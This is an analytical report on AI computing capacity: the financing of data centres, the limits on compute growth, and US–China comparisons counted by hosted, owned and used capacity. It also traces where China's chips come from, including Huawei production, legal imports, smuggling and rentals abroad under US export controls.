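A delay postpones that revenue rather than destroying it, so the loss is far smaller than a year's income. At a discount rate of 6%, receiving $10 billion of value a year later costs about $570 million, close to the $543 million in the model. The result therefore depends mainly on the site's value and its owner's discount rate.

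Waiting for power loses more money if the chips have already arrived. Nvidia's chief executive has said that a gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion, or $5 billion for 100 megawatts. IT equipment makes up about 80% of that. If $4 billion of equipment lasts four years, each year it sits without power wastes $1 billion, or about 16 times the yearly electricity bill. Companies can usually avoid this because the chips arrive last. Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that longer contracts with chipmakers could fix delivery dates and leave chips in warehouses.

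How much more a year's delay costs than a rise in the electricity price depends on the price of computing. In the model, 5% more revenue raises the site's value by 8.5%. If the same relationship holds when revenue falls, revenue would need to be only 11% lower for a doubling of the electricity price to be as costly as a year's delay. But electricity prices rarely double, and for a 50% rise to match the delay, revenue would have to be about 35% lower. Avoiding delay therefore seems likely to remain more important than cheap power unless the market for AI computing weakens badly.

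### How companies pay for it

Capital spending by the hyperscalers, the largest data centre operators, rose from $241 billion in 2024 to $416 billion in 2025 and $777 billion in 2026, according to Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*. Analysts did not expect this growth, and their consensus forecast for AI spending in 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion by July, The Next Web (2026) reported.

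The companies used to pay for data centres with cash from their businesses. That cash is growing about 23% a year. Capital spending is growing 70% a year, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited by The Decoder. The combined free cash flow of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, which is the cash left after capital spending, fell from $191 billion in 2025 to $14 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing*. Their net borrowing rose from $90 billion to $163 billion over the same periods. Alphabet has also raised $85 billion by selling shares.

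AI developers have less cash and need more complicated financing. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how Anthropic obtained over a gigawatt of Google's TPUs. A company created for the deal is borrowing $34.5 billion to buy the chips and leasing them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which profits from TPU sales, has promised to cover most of the lenders' losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. The largest part of the debt backed by Broadcom pays 5.75% interest, while the unbacked part pays 8.5%, partly because its holders are repaid last. Another $15.2 billion of loans, with conditional support from Google, is paying for 1.43 gigawatts of data centres. The debt for chips and buildings comes to roughly $45 billion per gigawatt.

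Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit, since lenders arranged much of this money when Anthropic's annualised revenue was still around $9 billion. The Information, introducing a panel of executives from the AI chip rental companies Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, called capital the primary bottleneck, not computing equipment. Both may be right about different companies, because a smaller cloud company can't count on Broadcom or Google to guarantee its debts. The guarantees also mean that if demand for AI fell, the developers, their lenders and their suppliers would all lose money at the same time.

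China is spending far less than the United States. Rhodium Group expects Chinese companies to invest 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) in AI infrastructure in 2026, twice as much as in 2025. That is about 17% of the roughly $800 billion Rhodium cites for American data centres. A chip shortage, which US export controls have worsened, explains part of the gap. Tencent's capital spending fell during 2025 because it could not get enough chips.

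Money is also tight in China. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu had a combined free cash flow of 170 billion yuan in 2025 and minus 16 billion in the first half of 2026. They depend on e-commerce and advertising for cash, and Chinese household spending is growing more slowly. Chinese AI companies rely on bank loans and share sales and have not yet turned to bonds. Rhodium Group therefore thinks further expansion probably depends on the stock market. It forecasts that investment will grow 39% to $193 billion in 2027.

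### How long growth of 2.5× a year could last

Analysts disagree about which limit matters most. Epoch AI and techsoda point to memory. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, says power is his company's biggest problem, but Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis argues in *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute* that the US can add 20 gigawatts a year and that wafers and memory will be the limits by 2030. For 2026, the evidence suggests that memory limits the world's total supply of AI chips, because memory makers have sold everything they can produce. Power matters more for which companies and countries can use the chips.

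Part of the growth comes from better chips, so most inputs can grow more slowly than 2.5× a year. The requirements below are based on past rates of improvement.

| Limit | Growth needed per year | Growth in supply | When 2.5× would become hard to sustain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 2× to 2.5× | 1.9× in 2025, by value | Already |
| Packaging | 1.85× | about 1.9× in 2025 and 2026 | After 2026, if expansion slows |
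| Electricity | 1.8× | perhaps 20 GW a year in the US | 2027 to 2028 |
| Money | 1.9× | 1.9× in 2026 | 2028 |
| Wafers | 1.85× for AI chips | 1.2× to 1.3× for all chips (assumed) | 2029 to 2031 |

**Memory.** Micron valued the HBM market at $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. The H200 has 141 gigabytes of HBM per H100e and the B300 has 114, about a fifth less. If HBM supply grew as fast as the market's value did, and memory per H100e fell by another fifth, computing capacity could grow about 2.4×. The figure could be lower because some of the market's growth may have come from higher prices. Faster chips with no extra memory would raise the H100e total further but would help less with inference.

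Dean assumed that better silicon would contribute 1.35× a year to the growth in computing capacity, which leaves 1.85× a year to come from more silicon. TSMC's packaging capacity has kept up with that rate so far. To keep doing so, it would have to reach about 240,000 wafers a month by the end of 2027 and 450,000 a month by the end of 2028.

**Electricity.** Leading chips become about 40% more energy-efficient each year, according to Epoch AI. In the Europe 2031 scenario, which builds on Dean's forecast, the world's AI data centres need about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026, 54 by the end of that year, 96 by the end of 2027 and 171 by the end of 2028. If the US hosted three-quarters of the additions, it would need about 18 gigawatts of new supply in 2026, 32 in 2027 and 56 in 2028. Patel's 20 gigawatts a year would be enough only for 2026. Flexible use of the existing grid could cover much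 of the rest, but only if utilities and regulators agreed quickly.

**Money.** The amount of computing per dollar doubles about every 2.5 years, so spending would have to grow 1.9× a year to sustain the growth in computing capacity. The hyperscalers would spend about $1.5 trillion in 2027 and $2.8 trillion (some 8% of current US GDP) in 2028. If their operating cash flow kept growing 23% a year, they would have to raise about $550 billion in outside funding in 2027 and $1.7 trillion in 2028. The 2027 amount is less than twice the rate at which they borrowed in early 2026. The 2028 amount would probably require a large rise in AI revenue. Such a rise is possible, as Anthropic's annualised revenue grew from about $9 billion to over $47 billion in the first five months of 2026. Analysts expect spending of only $1.1 trillion in 2027 and little growth after that, though their forecasts for 2026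 were much too low.

If the total supply of advanced wafers grew 30% a year, AI chips would need about half of it in 2029 and all of it in 2031. With 20% annual growth, AI chips would need all of it in 2030.

Europe 2031 estimates a similar date from the number of EUV lithography machines. It expects about 700 by 2031, which could produce 390 to 430 gigawatts of AI chips from 2026 onwards if half their capacity went to AI. Growth of 2.5× a year would exceed that in 2030. In its scenario, annual growth slows from about 2.2× today to 1.25× by 2031, mainly because lithography limits chip production. The world would still have about 370 gigawatts of AI computing capacity by then, 12 times as much as at the start of 2026.

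## Three ways to assign computing capacity to a country

An AI chip can be located in one country, belong to a company from another and run models for a company from a third. National totals therefore depend on how chips are assigned to countries. Hosted capacity assigns each chip to the country where it is located, owned capacity to its owner's home country, and used capacity to the home country of whoever runs work on it. At the end of 2025, the United States led China in AI computing capacity by at least 13 to 1 according to the best-known count of ownership, but by at most about 6 to 1 when measured by use.

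### Which question each count answers

The three methods can assign the same chips to different places. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) describes how Megaspeed, a nominally Singaporean company, bought Nvidia servers, installed them in data centres in Southeast Asia and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. The chips it rented out this way count towards Southeast Asia's hosted capacity, Singapore's owned capacity and China's used capacity.

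Hosted capacity shows which country's laws apply to the chips. The host government can tax a data centre, inspect it, cut off its electricity or, in a crisis, seize the chips. The government would have trouble keeping seized chips useful for long, because the manufacturer could refuse to repair them or sell the country more.

Counting capacity by owner shows who earns the profit, who decides which customers get the chips, and which government can put pressure on the owner, even over a site abroad. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) draws a similar distinction between where companies have their headquarters and where activity takes place, across the AI supply chain from raw materials to finished services. Companies headquartered in Switzerland hold nine positions in that chain, while activity in Switzerland accounts for one. Vietnamese companies hold one position, but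 activity in Vietnam accounts for four. Liu and Turobov warn that neither headquarters nor local activity is enough to establish government control.

Used capacity shows who can build and run AI models now. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, so counting chips by owner would make two of the leading developers look minor. When someone in India asks ChatGPT a question, OpenAI runs the computation, so the capacity counts as American. Used capacity is therefore a poor measure of who benefits from the answers.

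Rented capacity is also the easiest to lose. Renting advanced chips to Chinese companies outside China was generally legal if neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent was headquartered in China. In November 2026, the US Commerce Department issued a regulation to restrict such remote access (Kurland, 2026, *New Export Controls on Remote Access*). The US government can thus affect the capacity China uses even when the chips are outside the United States.

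The categories are sometimes hard to apply. Alibaba reportedly lent Megaspeed money and took Megaspeed's Malaysian business as collateral, and New York Times reporters who visited Megaspeed's Singapore office heard that most of the company's directors were based in China. An analyst could therefore reasonably call its chips Chinese-owned. Their location is also in dispute. Nvidia could not find about 50,000 of them in an audit in late 2025, and US officials suspect that some went to China. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any.

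Most rental deals don't complicate national totals, because the owner and user come from the same country. Microsoft rents some capacity from smaller cloud companies and then rents it out, and Meta rents from Google and CoreWeave. These deals change how companies rank, but not the American total.

### Hosted capacity

In the 2025 supercomputer dataset of Pilz and colleagues, about 75% of the computing performance is located in the United States and 15% in China. The dataset covers only a small part of world capacity, and Chinese systems are especially hard to find.

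Broader data nevertheless lower China's share. Epoch AI puts the US share at 72% and China's at about 10%, a ratio of about 7 to 1. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, this estimate dates from October 2026 and combines customs records with figures on domestic production. The supercomputer dataset probably missed a great deal of American capacity too, including many of Google's TPUs, and American companies have since added chips much faster than Chinese ones.

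Customs records are also incomplete. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers this difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggling.

A separate count supports the figure of about 10%. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up the chips that China has bought legally, smuggled in or made, and arrives at about 1.8 million H100e inside the country. That is 9% of the roughly 20 million H100e that makers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

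A Chinese government figure may also agree. A reader's comment on the ChinaTalk article cited an official speech that put China's AI computing capacity at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. This equals about 1.6 million H100e if officials meant 16-bit arithmetic, but only 0.8 million if they meant 8-bit.

China looks much stronger when analysts count electricity instead of chips. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, SemiAnalysis, 2026) estimates that the US will have 56 gigawatts of data centre capacity at the end of 2026, and that China will have over 24 gigawatts, more than Europe, the Middle East and Africa combined. On these figures, the US lead is only about 2.3 to 1.

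Much of this capacity powers ordinary servers for websites, storage and business software, and China's AI chips also do less computing per watt. The power figures show how many AI chips China has room for if it can get them, but they are a poor guide to how many it has. Published estimates of China's data centre capacity also differ by a factor of 15.

### Owned capacity

According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, and their share had been falling. Google owned the equivalent of about 5 million H100 chips, almost 4 million of which came from its own TPUs. Its total was a quarter of the world's capacity and nearly five times that of all Chinese companies combined.

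Epoch AI estimates that the five American hyperscalers' share rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71%. The full American share must have been higher, because CoreWeave, xAI and other US companies owned part of another 24%, but it could not have been more than about 95%.

Epoch AI assigns ownership informally. It credits a technology company with chips that outside investors partly own, as they do at some of xAI's data centres, so its data don't show a foreign investor's stake in an American site. It counts chips that an AI developer rents from a cloud company as the cloud company's. Its "China" category covers companies based in mainland China and does not imply that the Chinese state owns the chips.

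The 5% figure understates the computing capacity Chinese companies own because it excludes smuggled chips and chips from Chinese makers other than Huawei. Epoch AI separately estimates the smuggled chips at 660,000 H100e through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. ChinaTalk counts about 200,000 H100e from the other Chinese chipmakers. With both included, Chinese companies owned about 1.9 million H100e, or between 9% and 10% of the world total.

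That is almost the same as the amount hosted in China, which makes sense because most chips owned by Chinese companies are probably there. The gap between 5% in Epoch AI's ownership data and 10% in its location data therefore comes mostly from chips missing from the ownership count. The choice of definition matters little for China but more for the US, whose hyperscalers often build data centers abroad.

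### Used capacity

Chinese companies can use considerably more computing capacity than they own. ChinaTalk estimates that they had access to about 2.8 million H100e, including just over 1 million rented abroad. Grunewald finds that smuggled and remotely accessed chips make up almost half of China's AI computing capacity, compared with slightly more than half in ChinaTalk's count.

The rented part is the least certain. ChinaTalk started from known projects, such as a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle runs for ByteDance, and applied a multiplier to account for unreported deals. Its estimate ranges from 600,000 to 1.8 million H100e. None of the four big American cloud companies would tell ChinaTalk how much of their capacity serves Chinese customers.

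A second ChinaTalk article, by Nick Corvino, instead estimated how many chips China would need to train and run its models. It reached nearly the same total, and the two writers compared results only after finishing. The agreement is encouraging, but some of it may be luck, because both estimates have wide ranges. The 90% range for the chip count alone is 1.8 million to 4.8 million H100e.

Rented chips may be less useful to Chinese companies than chips at home. The delay in sending data over long distances seems unlikely to be a serious obstacle, although ChinaTalk argues that it probably prevents these companies from using rented chips for large-scale training. During training the chips mostly exchange data with one another inside the data centre, and engineers in China need only send instructions and receive results. Chinese rules on sending user data abroad may be a bigger problem, as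 the reader who pointed to the official speech suggested, and so may the scattering of rented chips across many sites.

The table below applies all three definitions to a world total of 20 million H100e. The hosted figure for the US uses the 72% share reported by Epoch AI, and the owned figures include only the five hyperscalers. The used figure for the US includes all capacity that Chinese companies did not use. This is too high because European, Japanese and other companies also use AI chips.

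| Capacity at the end of 2025 | United States, million H100e | China, million H100e | US lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted | 14.4 | 1.8 | 8 to 1 |
| Owned, by Epoch AI's count | at least 14.2 | just over 1 | at least 13 to 1 |
| Owned, with missing chips added | at least 14.2 | 1.9 | at least 7 to 1 |
| Used | at most 17.2 | 2.8 | at most 6 to 1 |

Across ChinaTalk's range, the upper limit on the American lead in used capacity would fall between 3:1 and 10:1. Uncertainty about China's smuggling and rentals therefore affects the comparison at least as much as the choice of definition does.

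### Pilz and Khan's projection

*How to Increase America's AI Lead Over China* (Pilz and Khan, 2026) projects an American lead of 11 to 1 when chips are assigned to countries by location and 8.1 to 1 when they are assigned by user. Both ratios are about a third higher than those in the table for the end of 2025, which is consistent with the decline in China's share.

Chinese companies' rentals abroad, which Pilz and Khan put at 670,000 B300e, account for the difference between the two ratios. This makes it possible to work out roughly how much capacity they assume in each country. Let C be the capacity in China, in millions of B300e. The US then hosts 11 × C, and Chinese companies use C + 0.67. If American companies use exactly as much as the US hosts, then:

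11 × C = 8.1 × (C + 0.67)

This gives 1.9 million B300e in China and 20.6 million in the US. But American companies also use chips abroad, and foreign companies use chips in the US. The next table shows how much the estimate depends on the balance between the two.

| Capacity American companies use | Hosted in the US, million B300e | Hosted in China, million B300e | Used by Chinese companies, million B300e |
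|---|---|---|---|
| As much as the US hosts | 20.6 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| 0.67 million less, because all Chinese rentals are in the US | 23.1 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| 1.5 million more, because of American data centres abroad | 14.9 | 1.4 | 2.0 |

Rounding adds further uncertainty. If the ratio of 11 to 1 was rounded from a value between 10.5 and 11.5, the American total in the top row could be between 18 million and 24 million.

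These figures can be checked against the world's total stock. The top row implies about 52 million H100e in the US. If that were 72% of the world total, the world would have 72 million H100e, a level it would not reach until the spring of 2027 at recent growth rates. The bottom row implies 38 million H100e in the US and 52 million worldwide, within the range of 49 million to 60 million expected for the end of 2026. So either the projection is for 2027 or it includes substantial capacity that American companies have abroad. In both cases, China's hosted capacity comes to between 3.4 million and 4.7 million H100e, about two to two and a half times ChinaTalk's count.

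In this projection, the rentals make up between a quarter and a third of the capacity that Chinese companies use. If the new American regulation ended all of them, the lead measured by user would rise to at least 11 to 1, the same as the lead measured by location. A partial or poorly enforced ban would have less effect.

Pilz and Khan also compare capacity at the company level and find an American lead of 10 to 1, with an interval from 6 to 18. That interval contains both national ratios, 8.1 and 11, so policy arguments should not rely much on the difference between them.

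The American lead over China is 6.2 to 1 when measured by memory bandwidth, about a quarter below the ratio by user and 44% below the ratio by location. The lead is smaller on this measure because Chinese capacity includes many chips, such as the H20, that are slow at arithmetic but have relatively fast memory. An analyst who cares mainly about how many AI agents a country can run might prefer this ratio, although it leaves out the links between chips.

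### A ranking that counts chips nobody has installed

One widely repeated ranking of countries gives the United States 39.7 million H100e and the United Arab Emirates 23 million. Their total of 62.7 million is more than the whole world is likely to have even at the end of 2026. The Emirates' figure alone is about one and a half times the roughly 15 million that Epoch AI counted worldwide in January 2026.

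The Emirati figure also implies an implausible demand for electricity. Even if all the chips were B300s, 23 million H100e would require about 11 gigawatts, not counting cooling and other equipment. That is roughly as much as all the world's AI chips needed at the start of 2026.

Location data also rule it out. Epoch AI estimates from customs data that all countries other than the US and China share 18% of capacity. Europe, the Gulf, Japan, India and the remaining countries would then together have about 7 million of the roughly 40 million H100e that makers had sold by the end of September 2026.

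The ranking almost certainly counts planned data centres as if they already existed. Public lists of AI clusters often contain both. The Epoch AI data that Federal Reserve staff used include projects planned through 2030. The Fed staff charted existing and planned clusters separately, and placed projects with no opening date in 2030. Adding up all the entries for each country would combine working chips with those that have only been announced.

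This mistake favours countries that announce large projects early and in public. It particularly understates China's position, because so little information exists on its planned sites that the Fed staff left them out of their chart. A ranking that makes this mistake could place the Emirates far above China, though China hosts about a tenth of the world's capacity and the Emirates can have only part of the 18% left for all other countries.

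## Where China's computing capacity comes from

At the end of 2025, Chinese companies could use about 2.8 million H100 equivalents (H100e) of computing capacity, which came from five sources. Factories in China made some of the chips, and foreign factories made others to Chinese designs. Chinese companies also imported chips legally, smuggled them in and rented them abroad. US export controls affect each source differently, so the mix determines how much capacity a new US rule can take away.

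| Source | Capacity at the end of 2025, million H100e | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chips made in China | 0.2 to 0.35 | – |
| Chips made abroad for Chinese designers | 0.55 to 0.7 | – |
| Legal imports | 0.46 | 0.40 to 0.57 |
| Smuggled chips | 0.45 | 0.19 to 1.35 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 | 0.6 to 1.8 |

The figures are ChinaTalk's, except that the first two rows split its estimate for all Chinese-designed chips (0.9 million H100e, range 0.56–1.1 million) by who made the silicon.

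### Chinese designs from foreign factories

Huawei designs the Ascend chips but relies on other companies to make them. US and Taiwanese controls bar TSMC from making advanced chips for mainland Chinese companies. TSMC nevertheless shipped an estimated 2 million or more Ascend dies to shell companies acting for Huawei, according to Blablová and Rahman. TSMC had officially made the dies for the Chinese firm Sophgo, but they matched those in the Ascend 910B. TSMC has stopped supplying Sophgo and says it complied with the controls.

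Two million TSMC dies would be enough for almost everything Huawei had sold by the end of 2025. ChinaTalk counts 600,000 Ascend 910Bs, with one die each, and 650,000 910Cs, with two, so Huawei needed about 1.9 million dies. These chips come to 0.7 million H100e. Chinese factories also made Ascend dies, so some of the TSMC dies probably failed in assembly or stayed in storage. If three-quarters of the TSMC dies ended up in finished chips, they account for about 0.55 million of the 0.7 million H100e. The split in the table also assumes that Chinese factories made all the chips from other Chinese designers, another 0.2 million H100e, which may not be true.

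Much of the memory was foreign too. A teardown of the 910C found HBM from South Korean makers, and Chinese firms had stockpiled more than 10 million stacks before US controls on HBM took effect in December 2024. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its foreign dies and stockpiled memory in 2026.

A US rule of November 2026 should make the dies harder to replace. Chip factories already have to presume that an advanced chip is a restricted AI chip unless evidence shows otherwise. The rule gives designers based in certain countries fewer ways to overcome that presumption, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

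### Memory limits Chinese production

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The 2026 chips would amount to 880,000 H100e, less than 4% of the 23 million H100e that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce. The estimate depends on how much memory Huawei can get from each supplier. The last column below converts each chip to H100e at its own rate and adds up to slightly less than Epoch AI's total because of rounding.

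| Chip | Likely source of its memory | Chips in 2026 | Million H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Chinese-made memory, slower than HBM | 750,000 | 0.38 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled Samsung HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 0.33 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese-made HBM | 240,000 | 0.12 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 0.04 |

Chips with foreign memory make up about 42% of this output by rated speed, and chips with Chinese-made HBM only 14%. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is expanding fast. Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis figures in which CXMT starts 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025, 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. But other Chinese chip designers, such as Cambricon and Alibaba, want the same memory, and a wafer takes about five months to become part of a finished chip. With Chinese-made HBM alone, Huawei would make about 1 million H100e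 in 2028, hardly more than in 2026. Most of the new supply would replace the foreign memory and the slower substitute.

Processors are less of a constraint. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* conservatively estimates that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, will have capacity for about 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. If SMIC used all of this capacity for Ascend dies, it could make tens of millions a year, far more than the roughly 3 million needed for Huawei's 1.5 million chips.

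SMIC's dies are worse than TSMC's because export controls keep EUV machines out of China. Its best process in mass production fits about half as many transistors into a square millimetre as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin. Blablová and Rahman reported in 2025 that fewer than half of SMIC's chips worked, compared with 90% of TSMC's. Huawei has adapted by shrinking each die from about 665 square millimetres in the 910C to 400 in the 950, since a smaller die is less likely to contain a defect. If half of the larger dies worked, about two-thirds of the smaller ones would work at the same density of random defects.

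The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, has a much lower estimate of Huawei's output. According to testimony published by the Hudson Institute, IFP estimates 62,000 to 160,000 B300e for 2026, against 6.89 million for the United States. That range equals about 160,000 to 400,000 H100e. Epoch AI's 880,000 H100e equals about 350,000 B300e, which would be 5% of IFP's American total, compared with 1% to 2% for IFP's own range.

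The 950PR may explain much of the disagreement. Without it, Epoch AI's figures would give about 190,000 B300e, and with Chinese-made HBM alone they would give about 50,000. IFP's range lies between those two. The difference matters little for the comparison with the United States, but it changes the estimate of China's own supply by a factor of two to six.

Production could grow much faster near the end of the decade. In an optimistic case for 2030, Chinese memory makers start 2 million wafers a month and use 30% of them for HBM. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could then produce 12 million to 18 million H100e a year. This would be 14 to 20 times its 2026 output, but less than Nvidia is making in 2026.

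### What Huawei's chips can do

*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) reports that Huawei showed an accelerated version of its chip roadmap in September 2026. Huawei had already planned to double chip speed with each new Ascend generation. Most of the gain up to 2028 has to come from putting more silicon into each chip, because SMIC's next process increases transistor density by only about 20%. Epoch AI expects the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, to come close to Nvidia's B200, which arrived in late 2024.

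The current Ascend chips compare better per dollar. If an Ascend 950DT costs $20,000 and a B300 costs $40,000, the two offer the same memory bandwidth per dollar, but the B300 has 3.4 times the 4-bit speed per dollar. Epoch AI assumed the Ascend price because no authoritative figure exists.

Huawei also tries to make up for slower chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 chips, compared with 72 in an Nvidia rack, and a system with 8,192 is due at the end of 2026. In the larger system, data travelling between distant chips passes through shared links that can become congested. The system should work best for jobs that software can divide so that most data moves between neighbouring chips. Huawei hasn't published the measurements needed to judge how well it handles other work.

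Evidence on whether Chinese chips can train large models is mixed. Blablová and Rahman found that developers had trained over 90% of 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 on Western hardware. The training runs that Huawei had disclosed by mid-2025 used only several thousand chips. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, has since claimed to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines this claim. If it is true, Chinese chips can now handle far larger training runs than they could in 2025, though not necessarily efficiently.

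### Huawei's data centre in Horinger

One of China's largest AI data centres is in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimate that its working chips are equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. The central estimate is 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest site, and the high end is about 12%.

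They estimated each building's power capacity from the cooling units visible in satellite images. They then worked out which Ascend chips Huawei could have installed by the time each building opened, allowing four months between sale and use. Moving fans and water vapour above the cooling towers helped to show which buildings were running. Their estimate was about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs across three buildings.

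Horinger's chips need a lot of electricity for the computing capacity they provide. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the power capacity of its computing equipment at 170 megawatts, or 2,100 watts per H100e. xAI's first Colossus required about 1,500 watts per chip in early 2025, including cooling. China's ample power supply makes this inefficiency less of a problem, but each unit of computing capacity still requires more buildings and equipment.

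A fourth building should raise Horinger's capacity to 104,000 H100e by the end of 2026, and a fifth should raise it to 141,000 in early 2028. By then the site would have cost about $13.3 billion.

Epoch AI searched widely for other large sites and found only two in China that are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. The 14-fold gap between Horinger and Colossus 2 is about twice the gap between the capacity hosted in China and in the United States, so China's chips seem to be more scattered than America's. Scattering matters most for very large training runs, because many smaller sites can serve users as well as one large site can.

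### Official totals in exaFLOPS

Chinese officials report the country's AI capacity in exaFLOPS, each equal to a billion billion operations per second. China had 788 exaFLOPS at 16-bit precision in June 2025, according to conference data cited in *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025). Dividing by the H100's 16-bit speed gives about 0.8 million H100e. The research firm IDC expected the total to reach 1,037 exaFLOPS by the end of 2025 and 2,782 by 2028.

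The official speech mentioned in a comment on ChinaTalk's article instead gave a total of 1,590 exaFLOPS for the end of 2025, which would mean capacity had doubled in six months. At 16-bit precision, the increase would be about 0.8 million H100e. That is hard to reconcile with estimates that Huawei produced about 0.53 million H100e in all of 2025 and that smugglers brought in perhaps another 0.3 million.

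A switch from 16-bit to 8-bit ratings could produce the same doubling with no new chips. China did add chips in those six months, so this can't be the full explanation. Officials may also have counted more data centres or included capacity that was not yet running.

Even when the precision is known, the capacity estimate depends on how an analyst treats chips such as the Ascend 910C, which lacks native 8-bit support.

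IDC forecasts 2,782 exaFLOPS for China in 2028. If that figure is measured at 16 bits, it equals 2.8 million H100 equivalents. That looks low, because China probably already had about 4 million in autumn 2026, assuming it hosted 10% of the roughly 40 million that makers had sold worldwide.

### Legal imports and the American rules

The US has tightened its chip controls in steps, and Nvidia has repeatedly designed new chips to stay within the limits. The rules of October 2022 restricted chips based on both their processing speed and the speed of their links to other chips. Nvidia then sold China the A800 and H800, which had slower links than the A100 and H100 but almost the same processing speed. A year later the US set stricter limits on processing speed, which took effect in November 2023, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions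 on Advanced Chips*. Nvidia's next chip for China was the much slower H20.

| Chip | Main period of legal sales ended | Chips bought by China | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | October 2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| Nvidia A800 | October 2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| Nvidia H800 | October 2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
| AMD MI308X | April 2025 | 32,500 | 22,000 |

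ChinaTalk considers these purchases the most certain part of its count because the sellers are public companies. The H20 makes up about half of the H100e, and its fast memory arguably makes it better than an H100 at inference. China's legal imports are therefore more useful for running models than their H100e total suggests.

In April 2025, the US began requiring a licence to export Nvidia's H20 chip to China. Nvidia sold none there in the quarter to July, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. Meanwhile, the US dropped a broader plan, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have introduced licensing for advanced chips worldwide. Two days before the rule was due to take effect, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, said it would not enforce it. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* notes that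 BIS also warned companies that using certain Huawei Ascend chips could violate US export controls.

In January 2026 the US stopped presuming it would refuse export licences for the H200 and began reviewing applications case by case, under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Sellers must certify that enough chips remain for American buyers, have the chips tested in the US, and check who will use them, including remotely, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* also lists a 25% tariff and a 50% cap on volume.

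The H200 has the same processing speed as the H100, so large sales would change China's position quickly. Selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029, according to *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations.

A lower forecast from early 2026 put China's total acquisitions for the year at 320,000 B300e, with legally imported H200s supplying about 60% and Huawei's domestically made chips about 25%. The H200 share implied almost 500,000 of those chips.

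These chips may not have arrived. A reader's comment on an Asia Society page said that ten approved Chinese firms had received none because Beijing had told buyers to wait. This is weak evidence, but it fits Rhodium Group's assessment in *Recursive Self-Denial* that Beijing is trying to forgo US chips to encourage self-reliance. The forecast may also have been far too low for Huawei. The 25% share it gave Huawei works out at about 0.2 million H100e, less than a quarter of Epoch AI's later estimate. Domestic chips probably overtook legal imports in 2026, partly because Beijing wanted them to.

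### Smuggled chips

ChinaTalk estimates that smugglers brought chips equivalent to about 140,000 Nvidia H100s into China in 2024 and 312,000 in 2025. These estimates can change quickly. The 2025 figure rose from 240,000 because of news of an alleged plan to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China.

Trade statistics suggest that the flow has grown. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) puts the value of suspicious trade in 2026 at $11 billion or more. At $40,000 each, $11 billion would buy 275,000 B300s, or 0.7 million H100e. The true number for that sum would be lower because servers contain other expensive parts. But the statistics miss some routes, and Nanos, Patel and Sherman believe that the largest source is chips re-exported from the United States.

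They also estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. This could be 1 million to 3 million H100e, depending on the chip type and on whether the figure includes cooling and other equipment. Even the low end is more than twice ChinaTalk's total for 2024 and 2025.

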